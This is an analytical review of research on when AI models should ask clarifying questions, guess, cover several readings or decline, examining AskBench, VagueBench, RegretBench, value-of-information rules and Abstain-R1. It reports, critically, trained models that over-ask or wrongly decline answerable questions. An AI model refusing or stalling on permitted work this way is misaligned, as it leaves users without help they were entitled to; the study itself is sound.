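*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, a benchmark built from exam and reasoning questions with known answers. In one half, a language model removes or blurs details that the answer depends on and lists them as a rubric. For example, it might remove the patient's age and history from a medical question. The assistant then has up to three turns to recover the details and answer. A judge model plays the user, decides whether each of the assistant's messages is a question or an answer, and grades the result. The other half tests whether assistants correct false claims in the question.

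Zhao and colleagues also used rubrics of this kind to train a small model, with the following rewards.

| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the final turn | −2 |
| Asks a question that misses every rubric item | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the rubric items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1 |
| Gives the correct answer on the final turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1 |
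| Is still asking on the final turn | −2 |

An early answer loses 2 points even if it is right. If the rewards are added together, an assistant that asks a useless question and then gives a wrong answer scores −1.8, slightly more than one that gives the right answer immediately. The scoring also deducts nothing for the user's effort, and a message that asks about six missing facts earns more than one that asks only about the fact that matters. On this view of helpfulness, a good assistant collects every listed fact before answering, however likely its guess is to be right.

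That view is reasonable for a doctor choosing a drug dose but harder to defend as a general rule. Every request in the training had something missing, so the model had no chance to learn when to answer without asking. Its accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. But on a separate set of tasks, the trained model answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, while the original model had answered all of them directly. All the published rates for clear tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks, which makes the size of the drop very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues accept that the model has become more conservative, and say that developers can adjust this to get the amount of interaction they want.

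### How VagueBench works

VagueBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, takes its requests from users of a commercial assistant rather than from exams. It starts with complete queries.

1. Language models list what each query contains. They separate its intents, meaning what the user wants done, from its details, such as a budget or a format. The average query has 1.4 intents and 4.6 details.
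2. A language model writes two vaguer versions. Take "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications." The intent-vague version blurs the task and keeps the details: "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications." The fully vague version is "Help me work on this article."
3. The assistant receives one of the versions and either asks a question or answers. If it answers, the conversation ends.
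4. If it asks, a simulated user replies. This user knows the complete query but reveals a hidden item only when the question matches it. In one example the user has typed "Palo Alto Japanese food" and wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person, preferably with a private room. A question about price gets the budget and nothing else. A question that matches nothing gets a reply such as "you decide for me".
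5. The conversation continues until the assistant answers, has recovered everything, or has used ten turns.

Zhang and colleagues then compute three scores. The ask rate is the share of queries that the assistant first answers with a question. The information acquisition rate is the number of hidden items recovered divided by the number of turns spent asking, so an assistant that recovers three items in four such turns gets 0.75. Coverage is an F1 score that compares the final answer with the full list of intents and details. Missing items lower recall, and unsupported assumptions lower precision. An answer that covers several readings would therefore probably score lower for including readings the user did not want.

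The table gives the ask rate for both kinds of vague query, and the coverage and acquisition rate for the fully vague ones. The test uses 250 queries of each kind.

| Model | Asks, intent-vague | Asks, fully vague | Coverage, fully vague | Items per question turn, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
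| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.67 | 0.87 |

No untrained model asked a clarifying question about more than 11% of the vague queries, and larger models did not consistently ask more. The models may well detect that a query is vague. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer directly when simply given the question.

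Prompting a model to ask clarifying questions makes it ask more often, but not more selectively. With the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions about 43% of the complete queries and 38% of the intent-vague ones. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports similar trouble with prompts. Its models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing.

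The training worked much better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded each question for the hidden items it recovered and for how good an answer it could lead to, and the trained model asked about only 5.2% of complete queries. Its answers also covered more of what the user wanted, though not all of that improvement can come from asking. Coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete queries, where the model rarely asked anything, and by about as much on intent-vague queries, from 0.49 to 0.64. Training seems to have taught the model to address more of the listed items in its answers, whether or not it had asked about them. Only the fully vague queries, where coverage rose by 0.29, show a clear extra gain that the questions could explain.

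### Whether "ask" is the right label

VagueBench marks "ask" as the correct response to every vague query. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave 100 of the queries to two graduate students. One student said "ask" for 98% of the intent-vague queries and the other for 96%, and both said it for all the fully vague ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models fail to ask questions they should ask.

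But the students judged whether a question was justified by comparing each vague query with the complete one, which the assistant never sees. A student who had read about the business dinner and the private room could tell that a general list of Japanese restaurants would disappoint this user, but someone who saw only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might reasonably think the user wanted a list. The students were judging with hindsight, so their agreement shows that the missing details mattered to the user, but not that an assistant should have known to ask. The sample also contained no queries that were complete to begin with, so a student who said "ask" to everything would have produced much the same result.

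The intent-vague queries show the problem most clearly. Most people who read "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" would guess that the user wants a summary. The user did ask for one in the original query, but the ask rate would count writing it as a failure.

Deleting details therefore makes "ask" correct by construction, because the label depends on the deletion and not on whether the best reply changes. AskBench gives a rough idea of how often the best reply stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of its incomplete questions correctly but collected all the missing details in only 12% of cases, so in at least 44% it was right without having all of them. Many of the questions are multiple choice, which probably helped. Zhao and colleagues' audit also found some questions where the deleted information wasn't strictly decisive. In a stricter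 version of the test, where the first message had to contain only questions, Gemini's accuracy fell below 6%. Since the model's knowledge hadn't changed, most of that fall must come from the rule. Zhao and colleagues describe this version as a stress test that isn't meant to reflect normal conversation.

Deletion may also create users who are unlike the people who really send vague requests. The queries in VagueBench come from people who had several requirements and wrote them down. After the deletion, a fully vague query leaves out about five items on average, so its wording is casual but the user's needs are still detailed. Somebody who chooses to type only "Palo Alto Japanese food" may have no budget in mind or need for a private room, and may only work out what they want by looking at some options. Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that preferences can emerge or change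 during a conversation while their hidden list stays fixed.

Both benchmarks also leave out the main advantage of a direct answer, which is that the user can correct it. They end the conversation as soon as the assistant answers, so the simulated user never gets to say "I meant Minnesota". A guess that states its assumption scores no better on the ask rate than one that leaves it unstated. The experiment by Laban and colleagues has other limits, but it is better evidence for asking first than any of the ask rates because it let the conversation continue after a wrong answer.

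### Whether complete queries test for over-asking

A benchmark in which every request needs a question would reward an assistant that always asks, so VagueBench also includes complete queries. The trained model's 5.2% on these queries is only somewhat reassuring, because they are an easy test. Only requests with plenty of detail passed the filter, so a model could learn not to ask about them just by noticing how much detail they contain.

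The harder cases are short requests that leave something out but should still get an immediate answer, such as the one about Rochester. VagueBench has no such category, because the researchers made its vague queries by deleting information and labelled them all "ask". An assistant that always answered the Rochester request with a clarifying question could still score very well on the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues did try their trained models on AmbigQA, which includes unambiguous questions as well as ambiguous ones. They report the share of ambiguous questions on which each model asked, which is its recall, R. They also report an F1 score for asking on the right questions. Precision, here the share of a model's questions that went to ambiguous queries, follows from those two numbers:

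precision = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

The trained version of Google's Gemma3-27B has a recall of 0.344 and an F1 of 0.447, which gives a precision of about 64%. The trained Qwen model's precision is about 68%. Asking at random would give a precision of about 56% to 60%, because that is the share of AmbigQA's questions that are ambiguous. The Qwen model asked for clarification on about 16% of the ambiguous questions and roughly 10% of the unambiguous ones. AmbigQA's labels are imperfect, but on short questions from real users, the training seems to have made the models ask more often without making them much better at telling when a clarifying question is needed.

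## The case for asking only when the question is worth its cost

An assistant that always answers will sometimes guess wrongly about a drug, while one that always asks will delay the nine people in ten who wanted colleges in New York. Some researchers therefore want the assistant to ask only if the reply is likely to improve the answer enough to justify the trouble of asking. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and applies it to AI assistants.

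### The rule

Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong answer −h, where h is the harm it does beyond being useless. Let p be the probability that the user meant the likeliest reading. An assistant that guesses can then expect

guess = p − (1 − p)h

Suppose that a question costs c and always reveals what the user meant, so that the assistant goes on to answer correctly:

ask = 1 − c

Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than p − (1 − p)h, which simplifies to

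(1 − p)(1 + h) > c

The left side is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, and the right side is the cost of asking. The table shows the results when the cost of asking is a tenth of the value of a correct answer (c = 0.1).

| Likeliest reading (p) | Harm of a wrong answer (h) | Guess | Ask | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Guess |
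| 0.95 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Ask |

The last two rows have the same wording and odds but differ in harm. An assistant that goes by its confidence alone would treat them alike. With this penalty for asking, an assistant should guess above 90% confidence if a wrong answer is useless but harmless, and only above about 97% if h is 2. In the Rochester example, nine users in ten meant New York, so guessing and asking come out exactly equal when a wrong answer does no harm.

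### Corrections and failed questions

The rule treats a wrong guess as the end of the conversation, whereas the message count in the case for direct answers assumed that the user would always correct it. One formula can cover both. Say that a share n of the users who get a wrong answer notice, and that correcting the assistant costs each of them k, after which they get the right answer. Asking is then better when

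(1 − p)[nk + (1 − n)(1 + h)] > c

If every user notices a wrong answer and correcting it takes as much effort as replying to a question, the left side can't exceed c, so asking is never better than guessing. This matches the result of the message count. If nobody notices, the formula reduces to the original rule. With p = 0.8, h = 0 and effort set at 0.1 for both questions and corrections, asking is better once more than about 44% of the wrongly answered users fail to notice. If a wrong answer also does harm (h = 2), the threshold falls to about 14%. So the dispute between the first two positions is largely about n, which probably varies a great deal between a list of colleges and medical advice.

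Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that does this kind of calculation. It lists five things the user might have meant, weighs them, and predicts the user's reply to each of several possible questions. It asks only if the reply would improve its answer by more than the cost of the exchange. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions in two versions, one where the first answer ended the conversation and one where a simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, the assistant, using a small Llama model, needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method tested, because it often answered without asking and waited for any correction. The simulated user knew exactly what it wanted and checked each answer against it, so n was close to 1,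 which favours guessing.

More reasoning did not lead models to this behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, it asked very few clarifying questions at any setting above "low", and its answers improved little. They think the model uses the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to decide whether a question would help.

The rule also assumes that users can answer the question and that the assistant can use their replies. If only a share q of users can answer and the assistant guesses for the rest, the gain shrinks to q(1 − p)(1 + h) while the cost c stays the same. At p = 0.8, h = 0 and c = 0.1, a question that fewer than half of users can answer isn't worth asking. Hardly anyone could answer a question about the caffeine gene, so it isn't worth asking under the rule, however much the gene matters. The gain also shrinks if the model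 makes poor use of replies, as many did in the experiments by Laban and colleagues.

### Covering every reading instead

A multi-reading answer can be added to the comparison. If it covers everything the user might have meant, it always contains the right answer, and its only cost is the effort of reading the rest. Call that cost d:

multi-reading answer = 1 − d

Covering several interpretations in one answer beats asking when d is less than c, and beats guessing when d is less than (1 − p)(1 + h). With p = 0.8, h = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the answer scores 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the question and 0.80 for the guess. The burden of reading the answer, d, grows with each interpretation covered, but the burden of a question, c, mostly doesn't. If every extra interpretation adds 0.03 to d, an answer can cover three of them for a total of 0.09 and still beat the question. A fourth raises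 d to 0.12, which is more than c, so the assistant should ask.

People seem to behave roughly this way. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose how to respond to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. When participants had no idea what the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if there were four drinks and were more inclined to ask if there were eight. When they knew the customer's likely preference, they asked less and more often named only the drinks that fitted it, at least when the full list was long.

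The researchers fitted a model to these choices in which a correct short answer is worth 1. Giving the full list had a cost of 0.11 with four drinks and 0.32 with eight. People became more likely than not to ask when the possible loss reached 0.18, which Tsvilodub and colleagues say could be read as the cost of asking. On that reading, listing had a lower cost than asking with the short menu and a higher one with the long menu, which is consistent with the rule. But the estimates are imprecise, and with an AI assistant the effort falls on a different person. A bartender has to recite the list, whereas an assistant produces it in seconds and the user has to read it.

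### *Clarify When Necessary*

An assistant that follows the rule needs an estimate of p. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tested several ways of getting one. They divide the handling of an ambiguous request into three steps: deciding whether to ask, writing the question, and answering using the reply. They tested only the decision. They used GPT-3.5, which was given all the readings, to write the question and the user's reply, so that a badly written question couldn't affect the results.

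Their own method, Intent-Sim, works as follows.

1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" it asks whether the user means awards won or nominations.
2. The model plays the user and replies to its own question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing. In the published example, 80% of the replies were "won" and 20% "nominated".
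4. The method computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out they are.

If the groups have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + …)

It is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.72 for the Grammy question and 1 for an even split between two readings. Simulating the user's replies as well as sampling several answers is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A model's answers may vary because it lacks information about who won an award or because the request doesn't make clear which award the user means. Asking the user helps only in the second case.

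Entropy is not quite what the rule calls for, though. A request with one reading at 90% and ten more at 1% each has higher entropy (about 0.80) than the Grammy question, so Intent-Sim would ask about it first, although a guess would be right more often. Entropy also doesn't account for harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most. In their test with GPT-5.4-mini, two such methods came close to theirs in correctness but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

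Zhang and Choi limited how many questions each method could ask, so they didn't have to decide how much improvement would justify a question. Each method ranks all the requests by uncertainty, and the assistant may ask about the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 30%. Choosing requests at random would capture the same percentage of the improvement that comes from asking about all of them, so a good method has to capture more. They tested the methods on question answering, translation, and a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

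Intent-Sim ranked requests best in four of six combinations of task and model, and three of those leads were statistically significant, but its scores were modest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at best and 0.50 for question answering with the smaller Llama 2 model. The models, GPT-3 and Llama 2, are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

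In the question-answering results for GPT-3, Intent-Sim captured 49% of the possible improvement with a budget of 30%, well above the 30% expected by chance. But the possible improvement was only about five percentage points, because many of the original questions were clear or had one obvious reading, and because the model still got some answers wrong after clarification. Asking 30 clarifying questions per 100 inputs therefore produced a little over two extra correct answers, or about 0.08 per clarifying question. At c = 0.1 and h = 0, even these well-chosen questions would have left users slightly worse off.

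A budget also implies a minimum benefit that a question must offer before the assistant asks it. If the assistant may ask a question on 30% of requests, that minimum is the benefit of the least useful question it asks. Unlike a minimum set directly, this one changes with the mix of requests. In a week when nearly every request is clear, the assistant would still ask questions on 30% of them.

### RegretBench

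Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, put an explicit price on the whole conversation. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives each vague request a list of possible intents and picks one in secret. For "What did Bernoulli discover?" the intents would be different scientists of that name. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words. The benchmark matches each question to a list of differences between the intents, such as profession or country, and a simulated user replies accordingly. Each conversation then earns

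reward = correct intent (1 or 0) − cost of the assistant's tokens − penalties

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The penalties include those for asking questions that don't separate the intents, asking questions after the matter is clear, and failing to answer by the end. A wrong answer scores 0 before deductions, so h is 0.

Ta and colleagues also compute the reward a reference planner would have received on the same request. The planner uses lists of intents and useful questions that the assistant is not given. Regret is the planner's reward minus the assistant's. The table shows ten of the sixteen results for factual questions.

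| Model | Correct intent | Questions per conversation | Token cost | Penalties | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 79.9% | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 79.6% | 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
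| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 77.4% | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | 4.58 | 0.48 | 5.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.1% | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent equally often, but Scout's regret was 0.56 against 0.34. Scout asked almost one more question per conversation, and about half the gap comes from tokens and half from penalties for questions that didn't help. A benchmark that recorded only the final answer would have called the two models equal. Both versions of Grok fall between them with the same success rate. (The published figures for Grok with reasoning don't quite add up, and its regret may be nearer 0.36.)

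K2Think's regret is very high mostly because it generates so much text. It asked about twice as many questions as Scout, but its token cost was about twenty times as high.

Comparing models with the planner adds less than the benchmark's name suggests. For nearly every model, reward and regret add up to just under 1, so the planner earned about 0.996. It almost always found the intent and lost almost no reward in doing so. Regret is therefore close to 1 minus the reward, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order.

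Normalised regret is more useful because it compares each model with the best policy of answering immediately. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately. On factual questions GPT-4.1 scored 0.58, so its questions were worth asking. On product searches, where a shopper's request could fit several products, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. None of the three did noticeably better than recommending a product immediately, and Grok did much worse.

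Ta and colleagues also tested simulated users who gave vague replies. With these users, Qwen asked nearly twice as many questions, yet its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Maverick's success rate held steady, but it also needed more questions. A penalty per question that suits cooperative users may therefore be too low for less helpful ones, because each question helps less.

### What a training penalty does

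Developers can also build penalties into training. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to say "I don't know" when a question can't be answered as posed, and then to explain what is missing. One such question asks for the value of x² + y without giving y. These requests are clear, so they are not ambiguous in the sense used here, and the model declines instead of asking. But it faces a similar choice between guessing the missing information and pointing out that it is missing.

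The model earned 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question and nothing for a wrong answer. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. The researchers then varied the penalty for declining an answerable question.

| Penalty for wrongly declining | Correct on answerable questions | Wrongly declined | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and explained the gap |
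|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With no penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. A penalty of half a point cut that to 23%, but the model also caught fewer of the questions that had no answer. The version without the penalty is therefore better suited to settings where invented answers are dangerous, and the version with it to settings where unhelpfulness is the bigger problem.

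We would expect this kind of shift from the rewards alone. Suppose a model answers 70% of answerable questions correctly and gives correct explanations 80% of the time. With no penalty, it gets more reward by declining whenever it assigns more than a 45% probability to the question having no answer. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 58%, and a penalty of 1 to 66%.

The training results only partly matched the arithmetic, however. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 should have made the model decline fewer questions of every kind, but it declined more of the unanswerable ones and fewer of the others. Liang and colleagues say only that the effect is not linear. A developer who picks a penalty can expect to shift the balance between answering and declining, but may have to train the model to find out by how much.

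### Who chooses the numbers

The main objection to the rule is that somebody has to supply c, h and p, and the answer depends on them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The system assigns a loss of 5 to carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 to asking about a clear one, so the robot acts only if it is more than five-sixths sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction might instead be unsafe, the loss for carrying it out is 20, and the robot has to be about 95% sure before it acts. Derner writes that these values "state a preference rather than an estimate". A factory manager more worried about delays could double the loss for an unnecessary refusal, and the data could not show that this choice was wrong.

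The choice of c can change which policy looks best. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games in which it had to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10. The table compares their method, which asks a question when the expected gain exceeds c, with the best of several simpler policies they tuned for each value of c.

| Cost of a question | Best simpler policy | Its score | Score of the value-of-information method |
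|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking a question was small, the method won without any tuning. It lost at the two largest penalties, and at 0.20 it did worse than an assistant that never asked anything. With accurate estimates, the method would do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model's estimates of the probabilities or of how much its questions would help must have been wrong. Dong and colleagues found that the model's stated probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

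RegretBench penalizes the assistant's tokens but not the user's effort. It therefore penalizes a short question less than a long one, even if the user has to look up the answer to the short one and can answer the long one in a second. The size of the penalty also affects the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tie on reward, at 0.66. If the models behaved the same, halving the penalty per token would put Gemini ahead by 0.73 to 0.72, and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead by 0.55 to 0.52.

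RegretBench also treats all the intents of a request as equally likely, which makes guessing look worse than it is. Zhang and Choi measured how much this can matter by scoring GPT-3 on ambiguous questions twice, once with every reading counting equally and once with the readings weighted by which answers the original annotators had given. Direct answers were right 23% of the time under equal weights and 52% under the more realistic ones. The gain from asking was also smaller under the realistic weights, at 10 points instead of 18.

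RegretBench also leaves out requests with one dominant reading. Ta and colleagues dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone who asks means the footballer, and asking which Neymar would be unnatural. This is a sensible way to select requests that need clarification, but it removes the cases where the rule tells the assistant to guess, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model that would ask about Neymar or Rochester. It tests whether models ask good questions and stop in time much more than whether they can tell when to ask at all. Ta and colleagues accept that other applications may need different trade-offs, especially where mistakes are serious.

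People's intuitions about when to ask don't provide the numbers either. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave people instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there was any doubt about what to do, but more doubt made no further difference. Raising the stakes, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. Under the rule, greater doubt and higher stakes should both have had larger effects. The researchers also point out that there is no obvious common unit for measuring wasted time and a broken door.

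The best reply to these objections is that every benchmark has to set penalties for asking and for answering wrongly, and most do so without stating them. Under a test that records only whether the first reply is right, a clarifying question scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. In the terms of the rule, c is 1 and h is 0, so asking can never beat guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists some of the most widely cited tests that grade this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring rewards unwarranted guessing about facts, and the same arithmetic applies to guessing about what a user meant. On vague queries, VagueBench's ask rate does the opposite, giving questions no penalty and answers no credit, and AskBench's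 reward deducts 2 points for an early answer even if it is right. Nobody would defend any of these values as a description of what users want, but writing them down at least lets people argue about them.

Rough estimates are often good enough, too. Guessing and asking are worth nearly the same close to the threshold, so a small mistake reduces the value only slightly. Suppose that c is 0.1, h is 0 and an assistant guesses because it thinks p is 0.95, but p is really 0.85. It earns 0.85 where asking would have earned 0.90. Mistakes matter more when the harm is large. If h is 9, an assistant that believes p is 0.995 will guess, and if p is really 0.95 it earns 0.50 instead of 0.90. So a developer needs good estimates of p mainly for dangerous requests, and for those it may be simpler to require the assistant to ask.

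Telling a model how its answers will be scored is not enough to make it follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a proposal by Kalai and colleagues on 12 versions of small open models. The prompt states that declining earns t, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if it is more than t sure, which is the ask-or-guess rule with h = 0 and t in place of 1 − c. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more as t rose, though at high thresholds they still scored less than if they had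 declined everything.

A developer can instead account for the losses outside the model, as Derner does with CATWAY. It estimates the probabilities from ten sampled verdicts and some separate scores, then uses simple arithmetic to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. On household instructions its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the losses and a robot with no safeguard. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In new settings, such as a factory cell, it was significantly better in only about half of the comparisons, though never significantly worse. It also needed eleven model outputs for each decision instead of one. The same arithmetic can be used in any setting, but it depends on the probabilities being accurate there.

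## The case for adding the missing context before grading

Malaviya and colleagues argue that the grade for a reply to a vague request is ill-defined if the grader doesn't know who is asking or why. More careful grading can't settle a disagreement like the one about coffee. They propose deciding who the user is first, describing that user to the grader, and only then asking which reply is better. A developer can combine this with any policy on when the assistant should guess and when it should ask.

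### How *Contextualized Evaluations* works

Malaviya and colleagues wrote the missing context as questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." They produced these pairs in five steps.

1. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which benchmark queries needed context, each model also wrote up to ten follow-up questions for those queries, with a set of plausible answers to each question. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, one question was about the budget, and the possible answers were economy, mid-range and luxury.
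2. The researchers kept the 1,881 queries for which all three models wanted context, and picked one model's questions at random for each.
3. The three models voted on every question, and the researchers dropped any that the models did not all consider important. About nine questions per query remained.
4. People checked a sample. Besides finding most of the questions important, they judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.
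5. GPT-4o chose one answer to each question so that the answers fitted together. The result describes a single imagined user, perhaps someone taking the family to Switzerland on a mid-range budget.

The researchers then compared replies in three settings. In the first, neither the models writing the replies nor the graders comparing them see the context. In the second, only the graders see it. In the third, both do.

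The study compared three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For each pair, people graded 100 queries in each of the three settings, with three people per query, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Five judge models also graded each pair, and none judged a pair that included itself. All these models date from 2024 and have long had successors, so it matters less which one won than whether the winner depends on what the graders know.

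### Agreement and reasons

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of graders who sided with the majority on each query. When graders saw the context, agreement among judge models rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on which two models' answers were compared and whether those models had also seen the context. All six increases were statistically significant. Agreement among human graders rose by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest increase was significant (8.7 points, for Claude and Llama when both had seen the context). The human study had only 100 queries per pair, so it could easily have failed to detect a real gain of four or five points.

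This measure makes agreement look higher than it is. If five judges chose between two replies by tossing coins, an average of 69% of them would be in the majority. Without context, the real judges scored 64%, 68% and 73% on the three pairs, so their agreement on two of them was about what coin tosses would produce. With context, they scored between 75% and 81%. People scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it. Their scores aren't far above chance either, since three people who choose at random and declare a tie a fifth of the time would average about 65%.

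The graders also explained their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about the surface of a reply, such as its length, tone or formatting, and those about its content. The share about the surface fell by 5 to 7 percentage points when graders saw the context. Part of that fall probably comes from the set-up, because judge models that saw the context were told to mention which parts of it the better reply had used, and GPT-4o's scheme counts such remarks as content.

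### The reversal between GPT-4o and Gemini

The table shows how often each model won, in percent, according to the majority of graders. The remainder are ties.

| Pair | Who saw the context | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40 – 49 | 39 – 53 |
| | Graders | 41 – 51 | 54 – 46 |
| | Graders and models | 53 – 33 | 68 – 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 59 – 38 | 47 – 47 |
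| | Graders | 46 – 36 | 45 – 55 |
| | Graders and models | 56 – 24 | 75 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 39 – 54 | 55 – 39 |
| | Graders | 37 – 50 | 47 – 53 |
| | Graders and models | 49 – 34 | 64 – 36 |

Without context, people and judge models both preferred Gemini to GPT-4o. When the graders and the answering models all had the context, both groups of graders preferred GPT-4o. Malaviya and colleagues take this as evidence that missing context can make a ranking unreliable. But the graders had a new standard and the answering models had also written new replies. The setting in which only the graders see the context helps to separate these effects.

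Gemini kept its lead among human judges in that setting. The ranking reversed only when the models saw the context as well, so the reversal seems to reflect how well GPT-4o used the extra information more than any change in the standard. The same is true of Gemma and Jamba. The counts are also small. The percentages imply that GPT-4o went from 33 wins and 40 losses to 48 wins and 30 losses, and Gemini's initial lead of seven in 73 decided cases could easily be chance.

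Judge models switched to preferring GPT-4o once they were given the context, even though the models writing the replies had not yet seen it. But the judges' instructions changed too. Without context, they were told only to pick the better reply, but with context they were told to choose the one that incorporated more of the user's constraints. The experiment can't show how much of the switch came from the context and how much from the new instructions.

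Giving the context only to the graders also moved the judge models away from people in two of the three pairs. The judges had agreed with people in preferring Gemini to GPT-4o, but then switched to GPT-4o. They also went from a draw between Claude and Llama to a preference for Llama, while people continued to favour Claude. On Gemma and Jamba, they moved towards the human verdict. The margins in the human verdicts are too small to settle who was right, but the judges' greater agreement with one another didn't guarantee agreement with people.

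Context may have changed individual verdicts even though the human win rates stayed steady. The imagined users varied from query to query, so knowing about them could have helped GPT-4o on some queries and Gemini on others, with little effect on the total. A ranking of models may therefore be the same with or without context, even when adding context would change many of the individual grades.

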